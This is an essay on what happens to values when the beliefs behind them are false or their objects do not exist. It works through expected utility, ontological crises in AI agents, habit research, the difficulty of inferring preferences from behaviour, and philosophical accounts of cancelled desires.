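# Values that rest on false beliefs and values whose objects do not exist

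## Terminal values, instrumental values and models of the world

What people want depends partly on what they believe exists, and some of those beliefs are false. Two villagers who believe in ghosts might both leave food at their ancestors' graves. The first wants a good harvest and believes that contented ghosts send rain. The second simply wants the ghosts to be happy. If both learn that there are no ghosts, the first no longer has a reason to leave food and may dig an irrigation ditch instead. It is much less clear what the second should do. This villager wanted the ghosts' happiness for its own sake, so there is no further aim to fall back on, and the original aim concerns something that does not exist.

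The second villager's wish is an example from Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on what it would take for a machine to help people get what they value. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what the machine should do. A believer who loses faith in a god can face the same difficulty with no machine involved. Stating this difficulty exactly takes a few terms from ethics and decision theory.

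### Wanting something for its own sake

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because they believe it will bring about something else they want. The happiness of ghosts is a terminal value for the second villager but an instrumental value for the first, who wants it for the sake of the harvest.

This usage follows Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a blog post intended as a reference for arguments about goals. It opens with a person who wants chocolate and pockets the car keys in order to drive to a supermarket that sells it. Few people value having keys in their pocket for its own sake. English obscures the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means, because people use "want" both for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin.

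Philosophers more often speak of intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the distinction through a series of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. We can keep asking why, but if each thing gets its goodness from the next, the series has to stop at something that is good in its own right. We can ask the same questions about wants. If we ask the two villagers why the ghosts should be happy, the first will mention rain, then the harvest, and then perhaps having enough to eat, while the second will find the question odd.

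Intrinsic value, as the encyclopedia entry describes it, concerns what is good, while terminal value concerns what a person wants. A person can want something for its own sake even if it has no goodness or does not exist. Similarly, an instrumental value only requires the person to believe that the means leads to the end. The ghosts' happiness was an instrumental value for the first villager, who believed it would bring rain, even though ghosts never sent any.

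People want many things both for their own sake and as a means to something else. Someone may value health in itself and also because it makes it possible to work, and a third villager could easily have wanted both the harvest and the happy ghosts. People also mistake instrumental values for terminal ones. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that lower crime is itself a means to preserving human lives and happiness.

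### Utility and the worth of an act

The verbal definition of a terminal value runs into trouble when the consequences are bad enough. Suppose that saving the sister's life would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Yudkowsky would then, with great sorrow, withhold the penicillin. Does this mean that the sister's life was only ever a means to something else? Surely not, and yet the decision to save her did depend on what would follow. To get around the problem Yudkowsky turns to a small mathematical model of a decision, with four parts:

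- a list of possible outcomes;
- a list of possible acts;
- a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's lights;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent performs a given act.

An outcome here is a whole course of events. "The sister recovers and the Earth survives" is one outcome, and "the sister recovers and a black hole swallows the Earth" is another. The agent can give the second a very low number without caring any less about the sister.

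The agent then works out the worth of each act, its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

In this formula, *a* is an act, *o* is an outcome, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that *o* will happen if the agent does *a*. Σₒ means multiplying the probability by the utility for every possible outcome and adding up the results. The agent chooses the act with the highest total.

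In the penicillin case, the sister either lives, with a utility of 1, or dies, with a utility of 0. The agent believes that the sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of giving the drug is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the expected utility of withholding it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent gives the drug.

Penicillin has no utility of its own in this calculation. U represents what the agent wants for its own sake, and P represents what the agent believes about causes and effects. If the agent came to think that the drug made no difference, the 0.9 would drop to 0.3 and the agent would no longer have a reason to give it, but U would not change.

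The model in this bare form has no place for instrumental values, because each act leads directly to an outcome. Adding chains of events makes room for them. If some state B usually leads to a valued state C, however B comes about, an agent can save effort by aiming at B and working out how to reach it. On this account, instrumental value is a planning shortcut that sometimes fails. For example, getting into the car is usually a good step towards getting the chocolate, but not if the agent does it by tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

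The model also separates the state of the world that a person wants from the state of mind that goes with wanting it, which people often confuse in conversation. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who thinks that everyone is selfish, and that a mother helps her son only because she enjoys believing that he is well. But a mother may die pushing her son out of the way of a truck, and she can hardly expect to enjoy anything afterwards. The philosopher answers that she acted on the feeling of importance she attached to the decision, but this concerns how strongly she favoured an act, when the question was which outcome she wanted. She has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, but her choice brings about his survival rather than a thought about it.

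The same is true of the second villager, who wants the ghosts to be happy and doesn't just want to feel sure that they are. A drug that restored the old belief would restore the villager's peace of mind, but it wouldn't make any ghost happier.

The formula is useful because it separates wants from beliefs, so we can ask which of the two a discovery has affected. It is not meant to imply that people have a tidy utility function in their heads. Yudkowsky describes the way people keep track of their goals as ad hoc, and thinks that working out one's own terminal values is slow and error-prone.

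### World models, latent variables and referents

An agent cannot list outcomes down to the last detail, so it describes them in terms of its world model, its picture of what exists and how those things behave. The kinds of things in that picture make up the model's ontology. Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that philosophers use the word in an older sense, for the study of the nature of reality, whereas computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. In the computer scientists' sense, an ontology belongs to a particular agent and can be wrong. Both villagers began with an ontology that included people, fields, rain and ghosts.

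An agent cannot directly observe most of what appears in its world model. Someone who rolls a die many times sees the numbers that come up and infers from them whether the die is biased and by how much. The bias is a latent variable, a quantity in a world model that the agent infers but never directly observes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a mathematical paper on when one agent's concepts will translate into another's, uses the die as a standard example, along with the temperature of a gas, which summarises the condition of a vast number of molecules. In Wentworth's account, ordinary things such as trees, rocks and cars are also latent variables, which a mind infers from the light that reaches the eyes and the vibrations that reach the ears.

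Another person's happiness is the latent variable that matters most here. An onlooker sees what looks like a smile but may be a grimace, yet people care about the happiness, not the smile. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a good life since, even if they never find out. The hope is about how the friend's life really went, not anyone's best guess about it. Wentworth concludes that human values are mostly about latent variables, and about their true state rather than the person's estimate of it.

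This creates a problem because a latent variable need not correspond to anything. A referent is the thing in the world, if there is one, that a concept or variable stands for. "Tree" has a referent, a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern and learn about one tree by examining another. The concepts of a ghost and a perpetual motion machine probably have no referents. Ordinary concepts can also lack a referent. Pärnpuu gives the example of a machine whose goal is to find its owner's sister, when the owner has no sister.

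These cases feel alike to the person who has the concept. The villagers thought of ghosts as residents of the graveyard, not as variables in a model. Good predictions don't distinguish the cases either. Wentworth and Lorell start from the fact that two models can agree on everything observable and still have quite different latent variables. One villager might attribute wet years to contented ghosts and a neighbour to the wind off the sea, and the two could forecast the rain equally well for a long time.

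### The coin-collecting robot

In 2012 Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, imagined a robot whose job is to find spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model consists of everyday objects that obey school-level physics and a simple psychology for the people and pets. Its utility function applies to states of that model, which is enough for collecting coins. Then a prankster "upgrades" the robot by replacing its world model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't provide one, so the function returns an error and the robot crashes.

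The fault is in the U term of the expected-utility formula. P is not at fault, because the robot's new beliefs are better than its old ones. But the robot now describes outcomes as arrangements of particles, and U has no rule for assigning values to these. Without a number for U(*o*), the robot cannot calculate the expected utility of any act, so it has no basis for choosing one act over another.

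An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values are stated in terms that its new world model no longer contains. The name comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which discusses machines that improve their model of the world and whose original goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc also proposed a way to compute a translation from the old model to the new one.

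People can go through something similar. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who bases her goals on the Bible, from going to church to choosing an occupation, and then stops believing in God. She does not crash, and she may go on helping the poor and find a new justification for it, while other goals no longer make sense to her. How serious such a crisis is is debatable, because most of her world model survives, including other people and the poor among them, whereas the robot lost every kind of object it knew. But the robot's coins still existed after the upgrade, while the ghosts at the graves never did.

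A change of ontology does not by itself cause a crisis. Both villagers stopped believing in ghosts. The first villager's utility function was about harvests, which the new model still contains, so only some beliefs about how to get them had to change. The second villager's utility function was about the ghosts themselves, which the new model does not contain.

The two villagers therefore raise separate questions. The first is which values a person should give up when a false belief is corrected. The second is what should happen to values that the person keeps, having held them for their own sake, but whose objects turn out not to exist. One proposal is to rescue such a value by attaching it to something in the new world model, though the second villager would want to know what that could be.

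## How a corrected belief removes an instrumental value

The villager who leaves food at the graves for the sake of the harvest, whom we can call the farmer, faces a choice that fits into two lines of arithmetic. Suppose an offering costs 1 and rain is worth 10. The farmer believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 with the offering and 0.3 without it, so the expected utilities are:

- with the offering: 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6
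- without it: 0.3 × 10 = 3

The farmer makes the offering. Then the farmer learns that there are no ghosts and that the chance of rain is 0.3 either way:

- with the offering: 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2
- without it: 0.3 × 10 = 3

Now the farmer keeps the food. The only change is that the farmer's probability of rain after an offering has dropped from 0.7 to 0.3. Rain still adds 10 to utility and an offering still subtracts 1, so the utility function is the same as before. That function never assigned a value to the ghosts' contentment. Their contentment mattered because the farmer believed an offering raised the probability of rain by 0.4, which made the offering worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 before subtracting the 1. Under the corrected belief, an offering doesn't raise the probability of rain, so the 4 becomes 0.

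The penicillin in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* would likewise lose its value to the agent if the agent came to think it useless. An instrumental value can even reverse. Someone who came to believe penicillin would kill their sister would try just as hard to keep it away from her.

The farmer may come to doubt the ghosts without ruling them out. If *q* is the probability the farmer gives to the ghosts existing, the chance of rain after an offering is 0.3 + 0.4*q*, and the offering scores 4*q* − 1 more than doing nothing. The farmer should keep leaving food until *q* falls below a quarter. A farmer who thinks the ghosts are probably a myth, but gives them a one-in-three chance of existing, still acts sensibly by leaving food.

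Correcting a belief can also undo a chain of wants. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who wants chocolate has pocketed the car keys to drive to the supermarket when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person no longer has a reason to drive there, get into the car or carry the keys, but still wants chocolate and orders a chocolate pizza.

### Hume on unreasonable passions

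The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an account of this in the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason discovers causes and effects, but a discovery matters to us only if we already care about the cause or the effect. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay a debt.

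Hume uses "passion" for both desires and emotions. He thinks a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false, any more than being thirsty or five feet tall can. We can call a passion unreasonable only because of a false judgment that comes with it. The person may suppose that something exists when it does not, or may choose means that are insufficient for the end.

The farmer's offering is a case of insufficient means. Hume says he wills such actions only in a "secondary" way, because he supposes they will cause what he wants, and that they must become indifferent to him once he discovers that they won't. The farmer also has to give something up to make the offering, and so ends up preferring not to make it.

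The mistake of believing in an object that does not exist is harder to classify. Hume's examples of passions that rest on this mistake include hope, fear, grief and joy. Someone who fears a ghost in the barn will stop being afraid on finding an owl there, but the fear was never a means to anything. Likewise, the second villager wanted the ghosts to be happy for its own sake. A person can also make one error without the other. If ghosts existed but had no power over the weather, the farmer would be wrong about the means but right about the ghosts. So we can't tell whether a value was instrumental just from learning that its object doesn't exist. We also have to know why the person wanted it.

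Hume expected the same result in both cases. He writes that our passions give way without any opposition as soon as we see that a supposition is false or a means is insufficient. This is convincing for the farmer. For the second villager, it is more of a prediction about psychology, and the expected-utility formula gives no reason to expect it, because the wish for happy ghosts was part of U.

Hume also insists that even in these cases, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. In the formula, the farmer's error was in P, so telling the farmer the truth about ghosts doesn't criticize the desire for rain. Hume then has no grounds to call someone unreasonable once they have given up the false judgment, whatever they still want.

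### Why an instrumental value can outlive its belief

If an agent worked out the expected utility of every act afresh, its passions would give way as soon as the beliefs behind them were corrected. People don't have time to do this, so a farmer who has made offerings for years is more likely to remember simply that offerings are good. Most people treat money the same way, because it would be exhausting to think through everything a sum could buy before deciding whether to pick it up. Yudkowsky compares such a shortcut to a cached value in a computer program, a result the program stores to avoid calculating it again.

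A stored value goes out of date easily because it combines a belief and a want in one number. You can't tell from the number 6 that it came from a 0.7 and a 10. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, a paper on how habits form, describes a common view in brain science that people choose in two ways. In deliberate choice they look ahead to the rewards an act will bring, and in habitual choice they rely on the stored values of acts. New information about ghosts affects deliberate choice at once, but it affects habitual choice only if the person stops to deliberate or if experience gradually lowers the stored value.

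We can work out how long this might take. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, describe a standard learning rule called Q-learning. Leaving out the later consequences of an act, the rule is:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the learner revises the stored value. Suppose α is 0.1 and the farmer adopted the stored value of 6 from an older generation. An offering yields 2 on average, so the stored value drifts towards 2. On average, it takes fourteen seasons of offerings to fall below 3, the value of doing nothing.

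Experiments on rats show something similar, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes their usual design. Rats learn to press a lever for food, some with moderate training and others with extensive training. The experimenters then make the food undesirable, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by teaching them an aversion to it, and count how often they press when no food arrives. The moderately trained rats press less, but the extensively trained ones keep pressing. These experiments change how much the animal wants the outcome, whereas the farmer discovered something about what produces it, but a stored value would be out of date in either case.

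Researchers disagree about whether people behave like the rats in such experiments. One well-known study found that people did after three days of training, but three later studies failed to reproduce the result. In two of these, most participants kept working for a food they had just eaten to excess, no matter how long they had trained, and the researchers concluded that habits had formed within a day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the food, perhaps because they meant to eat it later.

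To test this, they replaced the food with money, so that the "devalued" outcome now meant a loss. They analysed the results of 107 students in Málaga, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. The amount of training made no difference, and most participants stopped working for the outcome that cost them money. Those who carried on tended to be people for whom the devaluation had not worked. In an unplanned analysis, carrying on was more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions. So an act that looks like a leftover habit may still have a reason behind it. If a villager who no longer believes in ghosts keeps bringing food, it is worth asking why before attributing it to habit.

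One possible reason is that the villager has come to want the ceremony for itself. According to *means-ends fusion theory* in psychology, an activity becomes rewarding in its own right when a person experiences it as achieving a goal. *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees' intrinsic motivation*, a study of people at work, summarises the theory and adds that the effect is stronger for more important goals. The theory explains how an offering could become attractive while the farmer still believes in it, but not whether the attraction would last after the belief has gone.

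A feeling can outlast its cause. Chappell gives an example in the discussion of the philosophical blog post *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009). A person who likes ice cream keeps getting a painful "brain freeze" from it and develops an aversion. Later they learn how to avoid the pain, but they still dislike ice cream, though no longer because of the pain.

If the farmer comes to value the ceremony for its own sake, the utility function itself has changed. Suppose the farmer values it at 4. With accurate beliefs about rain, the offering scores 0.3 × 10 − 1 + 4 = 6, against 3 for doing nothing, so the farmer is right to continue. A farmer who is only acting on an out-of-date stored value also continues, but would stop after recalculating.

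### The counterfactual test

Someone who lights incense "for the ghosts" may mean it, or may do it because everyone in the village does or because they like the smell. An obvious counterfactual test is to ask whether they would still want to light it if there were no ghosts. The value looks instrumental if the answer is no and terminal if it is yes.

The result depends on which belief we vary. The table shows what the person would do in four imagined situations, assuming they have a single motive and act on it sensibly. It divides the ghost motive in two, since the person may want the ghosts to be happy for their own sake or as a means to rain.

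| Motive for lighting incense | There are no ghosts | Ghosts exist but cannot send rain | Nobody else lights incense | The incense has no smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ghosts' happiness, for itself | stops | continues | continues | continues |
| The ghosts' happiness, for rain | stops | stops | continues | continues |
| Fitting in with the village | continues | continues | stops | continues |
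| The smell | continues | continues | continues | stops |

To tell the two ghost motives apart, we have to suppose that the ghosts exist but have no effect on the rain. Supposing that there are no ghosts would not work, because lighting incense is a means for both people and both would stop. More generally, to find out whether someone wants a thing for its own sake, we should suppose that the thing exists and leads to nothing else they want.

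Mixed motives complicate this. Someone who likes both the smell and the company of their neighbours might continue in all four situations, even if they don't value lighting incense for itself, because either motive is enough on its own. To test whether they do value it for itself, we would have to remove both motives at once by imagining odourless incense in a village where nobody else burns any.

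Even when a desire does disappear with a belief, it need not have been instrumental. Chappell's post distinguishes several ways in which a desire for a fruit could depend on the expectation that it will taste good:

- In an *instrumental* desire, the person really wants the taste, and any other source of the taste would do as well.
- In a *conjunctive* desire, the person wants this particular fruit and wants it to be tasty. Getting a bland one frustrates the desire.
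- In a *conditional* desire, the person wants this fruit on condition that it is tasty. If it is bland, the desire is cancelled, which is different from being frustrated.
- In a *contingent* desire, the person wants the fruit for its own sake and gets what they want even if it is bland. But as a matter of psychology they would stop wanting it if they learned that it was bland.

There is also *pure ultimate* desire, which does not depend on any expectation beyond the thing itself. Hume's example is also a fruit, which he longs for until someone convinces him that it isn't delicious. The example fits any of the four descriptions in the list, and under each one the longing stops when he no longer believes the fruit is delicious.

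Chappell remarks that mere instruments are replaceable, which suggests that a better question for these cases is whether the person would accept a substitute. The farmer would accept an irrigation ditch in place of happy ghosts, but the second villager would not, even if the wish for happy ghosts faded along with the belief in them.

A desire may also fade because it is hopeless. In the introduction to the *Treatise*, Hume claims that a desire vanishes as soon as we learn that it can't be satisfied, and he uses this to explain why philosophers can be content to leave ultimate questions unanswered. The claim is doubtful as a general rule, since people go on missing the dead, but where it holds, it weakens the test. The second villager might lose all interest in the ghosts' happiness simply because nobody can bring it about.

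People can also mispredict their own reactions. Yudkowsky recommends asking "Would you do X if Y?" to find out where our values come from. But he warns that such dilemmas can mislead, and that we probably don't store the full history of how we came to want things. The person with the incense may sincerely but mistakenly say it is for the ghosts.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

People can be wrong about their motives, but watching what they do may not reveal those motives either. One of the two farmers believes that offerings bring rain and does not care about the ceremony. The other has accurate beliefs and values the ceremony at 4. Both give the offering a score of 6 and doing nothing a score of 3, so an observer at the graves sees the same behaviour from each.

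Researchers who try to infer preferences from behaviour face this problem constantly. In machine learning, this task is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the preferences are represented by a reward function, which scores what an agent does in each situation. Rawat and Rust list the problem among the basic challenges of both this field and the similar methods that economists use. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the problem extends for agents that weigh present and future rewards in the uneven way people seem to.

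Watching for longer sometimes helps. We could tell both farmers the truth about ghosts and see who stops. But a farmer who carries on may value the ceremony itself or may be acting on an out-of-date stored value. To tell which, we need to know how well the farmer turns wants into actions, and we can't observe that directly either.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this problem by describing a person in two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner *p* represents everything that turns wants into behaviour, including reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together they produce π, what the person would do in every possible situation, so *p*(R) = π. The observer has to infer *p* and R from π. In these terms, asking whether someone lights incense as an end or as a mistaken means is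 asking how much of the behaviour to attribute to R and how much to *p*.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π, the person's policy, perfectly. Even then, any reward function R fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner, because some planner produces π whatever the person wants. A helper who acts on a guess about R therefore risks doing great harm. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which it is at least half as bad as the worst thing the helper could have done.

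That may seem like a trick, because most of these planners are absurd. The usual remedy in science is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. They then give three absurd explanations that are also very simple. Applied to the person with the incense, they are:

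- The person wants nothing, and has a planner that produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants only to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option by their own lights.

Any correct pair of planner and reward function produces π when we run the planner, so no correct pair can be much simpler than π itself. We can build each of the absurd pairs from π with a few extra lines of code, so their complexity is close to the minimum for any correct pair.

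A fourth kind of explanation may be more troubling. In the explanation we would consider reasonable, the person wants the ghosts to be happy and acts accordingly. The fourth kind reverses both parts, so that the person wants the ghosts to be miserable and consistently acts against their own wishes. The behaviour is identical, and the description is only a few symbols longer because it must specify the reversal, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes someone's values from their exact opposite.

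The result depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest name, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is noticeably more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that an account of human bias has to be very detailed, that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

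Critics have concentrated on this conjecture. They argue that the true pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour, since the behaviour is very complex too. In that case the absurd pairs would be slightly longer, because they have to contain a description of π. Critics also compare the argument with physics, where we could "explain" the history of the universe by a law that just lists everything that happens, but few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of nature.

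*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later post by Armstrong, restates the case in terms of information. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does, so we cannot deduce them from the behaviour without adding information. For example, people pay more for a thing after seeing an irrelevant high number, and they also pay more for better-tasting chocolate. We regard only the first as a bias, but a list of their purchases does not include that judgment. The critics answer that an explanation can contain more information than the facts and still be shorter. The laws of physics also cover events that never happened, yet they may be shorter than a list of all the events that did.

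The critics seem right that the conjecture is unproven, but the comparison with physics holds only in part. A physicist who divided the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in an odd way could still predict that history correctly. The absurd pairs also predict behaviour correctly, but they fail when someone uses them to decide what would be good for the person, which is what we want to know about the incense. And even if the true pair is the simplest, its reversed version is almost as simple.

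One objection to the reversed pair, raised in the discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, is that it is no more worrying than a thermometer whose numbers go down as the weather gets hotter, since the direction of the scale is arbitrary and we care about the heat. That is a fair point about numbers. But we can feel heat without a thermometer, while an observer who has only π has no other way to tell which direction the person cares about.

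Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that values are unknowable. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond both simplicity and observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In a later post, Armstrong suggests that it might be enough to give a machine a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true, though he expects this only to get it close.

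Most later work builds in assumptions of this kind. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) infers an agent's goals and beliefs together from its actions, using a model of how agents plan. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to the preferences and reasoning flaws of AI systems. Such methods can separate a mistaken means from an end if the model of planning is right, but a model can fit the behaviour well and still be wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a hidden factor extracted from people's choices may predict those choices well without being a stable value that anyone holds, so researchers should check their interpretation with the people concerned.

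With the incense, that means asking people why they burn it. Their answer is also behaviour, and we need an assumption to interpret it, such as that people are usually sincere and know something about their own motives. This assumption is reasonable but not entirely safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so it may matter whether we ask about the ghosts or the smell first.

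## What becomes of a terminal value whose object does not exist

The second villager wanted the ghosts to be happy for their own sake and then learned that there are no ghosts. It would be strange to say that the wish came true, and a little strange to say that it failed, because that suggests that the ghosts exist and are unhappy.

In *Desires* (*Mind*, 2008), the philosophers McDaniel and Bradley defended a third answer, that a desire which takes something false for granted is cancelled, meaning it is neither satisfied nor thwarted. Chappell illustrates this in *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about the paper, with a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. The child takes it for granted that Santa exists, and since he doesn't, the desire doesn't apply.

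### Giving desires a condition

The usual view of desire does not allow for cancellation. On this view, as Shaw (2019) states it in *Desire and Satisfaction*, a desire relates a person to a proposition, a claim that is either true or false. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) shows why it helps to spell out the proposition. If Nora wants tea, she probably wants it to be true that she drinks a cup soon, not that she owns a cup or drinks one some day.

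McDaniel and Bradley's objection starts from desires that people lose. In Shaw's reconstruction, Tom wants to eat but then loses his appetite. If he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, the proposition that he eats is true, so on the usual view his earlier desire is satisfied. If he goes to bed without eating, the proposition is false, so on the same view the desire is frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley think both verdicts are plainly wrong.

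The obvious repair is to write the condition into the proposition. Several philosophers have tried this, and McDaniel and Bradley offer counterexamples to many of the attempts. The Santa case shows the kind of trouble they run into:

- If the child wants it to be true that Santa exists *and* has a nice Christmas, Santa's absence frustrates the desire.
- If the child wants it to be true that *if* Santa exists, he has a nice Christmas, Santa's absence satisfies the desire, because the simplest kind of "if" claim in logic is true whenever its first half is false. By the same reasoning, an exorcist who destroyed every ghost would give the second villager exactly what they wanted.

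The child has the desire now. If we move the condition outside the desire, and say only that the child would want Santa to have a nice Christmas if Santa existed, we describe a desire in an imagined situation. The linguist von Fintel, in *Conditional desires*, illustrates the difference with the sentence "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me." The speaker has this wish now, but might not have it as a zombie.

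McDaniel and Bradley therefore relate a desire to two propositions, an object and a condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied when the object is true and frustrated when it is false. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. For the child, the condition is that Santa exists and the object is that Santa has a nice Christmas. An ordinary desire has a trivial condition that always holds, so it is never cancelled. McDaniel and Bradley compare a cancelled desire to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if its condition isn't met. They also compare it to the sentence "the king of France is wise". According to the philosopher Strawson, the question of whether that sentence is true doesn't arise, because France has no king.

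Tom's case complicates the account. His desire to eat is conditional on his still having that very desire, so a full statement of the condition has to mention a desire that is itself conditional. McDaniel and Bradley offer a more elaborate analysis to handle this. The Santa case doesn't need it, because its condition is about Santa, not the child's desire.

The idea of a cancelled desire is easy to overapply. Chappell thinks that someone who wants tea only if there is sugar simply wants tea with sugar, so running out of sugar thwarts the desire rather than cancelling it. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that an ordinary wish for Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not leading to a catastrophe, such as a billion deaths. Chappell replied that the wish is outweighed rather than cancelled, since one would still be sorry that Bob was not happy. Bradley agreed in the comments that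 this description was better.

Chappell's test is whether the lack of the desired thing is in some sense bad from the point of view of the person who wanted it. The result for the second villager depends on how the villager reacts to learning that there are no ghosts. A villager who grieves that the graveyard is empty has a frustrated desire, because it included a wish for ghosts to exist. A villager who is merely relieved that no ghost is suffering seems to have a cancelled one. While they still believed in ghosts, both would have said that they wanted the ghosts to be happy.

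### Shaw's defence of the usual view

Shaw thinks that McDaniel and Bradley's argument about Tom trades on an ambiguity in the word "satisfied", which can mean at least three things:

- The proposition the person wants to be true is true.
- The person's state of desire has a true proposition as its content.
- The state of desire ends in its normal way, as hunger ends through eating.

Satisfying a desire is different from ending it. A pill that erased Tom's hunger would end it without satisfying it. Shaw cites Wittgenstein's joke that if whatever ends a desire is what was desired, then a punch in the stomach that took away my wish for an apple was what I wanted all along. A desire may also continue while its content is true, as when someone with an insatiable hunger is eating but stays hungry.

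When Tom eats for his host's sake, his desire can't end normally because it has already ended. So we can rightly say that his desire was satisfied, in the sense that what he wanted came about, and also deny that it was satisfied, in the sense that it ended normally. When Tom goes to bed, he has not eaten and his desire has not ended normally. Shaw sees nothing wrong with calling the desire frustrated if "frustrated" just means "not satisfied". If it means that Tom felt frustrated, we can replace the word with "unsatisfied" in the usual view and leave the rest unchanged.

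This is a good answer about Tom, but it doesn't cover the Santa case, because Shaw's argument relies on Tom's desire having gone by the time we assess it. On Christmas morning, the child still wants Santa to have a nice Christmas, and there is no Santa. A defender of the usual view can say that "Santa has a nice Christmas" is false, so the desire is frustrated, and that this sounds odd only because we picture Santa having a miserable time. Following Strawson, we could also say that the sentence is neither true nor false. But then the usual view no longer divides all desires into satisfied and frustrated ones, and Shaw sets that option aside, as do McDaniel and Bradley.

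Shaw claims that Tom's case doesn't require cancelled desires, and that anyone who believes in them should describe a case that does. Shaw doesn't claim to have shown that cancelled desires are impossible, or that the usual view is better overall. The Santa case looks like a reasonable candidate for a case that requires them.

The second villager may also no longer have the desire after learning the truth. According to the most widely held theory in the encyclopedia entry, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about, and the villager now believes that nothing would. The entry discusses a similar case, in which someone seems to want pi to be a rational number. Some philosophers call this a wish and not a true desire, while others think the disposition is still there but never leads a sensible person to act. Hume expected such passions to give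 way at once, so he would presumably have seen no need for either description.

### Four ways to score the happiness of ghosts

We can turn the value "I want the ghosts to be happy" into a utility function in several ways. These functions agree closely enough when there is a fixed population of ghosts to look after, but they diverge when there are no ghosts.

| Version | How it scores a world | Score if there are no ghosts |
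|---|---|---|
| Total | Adds up the happiness of all ghosts | 0 |
| Average | Divides the total by the number of ghosts | Undefined, since 0 ÷ 0 has no value |
| Existence-demanding | Gives a fixed bonus if happy ghosts exist | No bonus, so the demand is unmet |
| Conditional | Compares worlds that contain ghosts by how happy the ghosts are | None |

The existence-demanding version corresponds to a frustrated desire, and the conditional version to a cancelled one. The total version fits neither description well. If there are no ghosts, the total is zero, which is worse than if there were many happy ghosts but better than if there were many miserable ones.

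The average version was already faulty before the villager learned that ghosts do not exist. Suppose the villager was 90% sure that ghosts exist. The expected utility of any act then includes 0.1 times an undefined number, so it is undefined too. Even a little doubt would have left the villager unable to compare acts, like Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot. The natural fix is to assign some utility to worlds without ghosts.

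Which number should it be? As long as the villager is sure that there are no ghosts and that nobody can make any, it doesn't matter. Call the number *c*, and let V(*o*) be the value of everything else the villager cares about in outcome *o*. The expected utility of an act is then:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × (V(o) + c) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o) + c

The *c* comes out of the sum because the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. It is the same for every act, so it can't change which act ranks highest. If digging an irrigation ditch is worth 6 and mending a roof is worth 4, the villager digs the ditch, and he still does so when a penalty of 100 for the absence of ghosts lowers the scores to −94 and −96.

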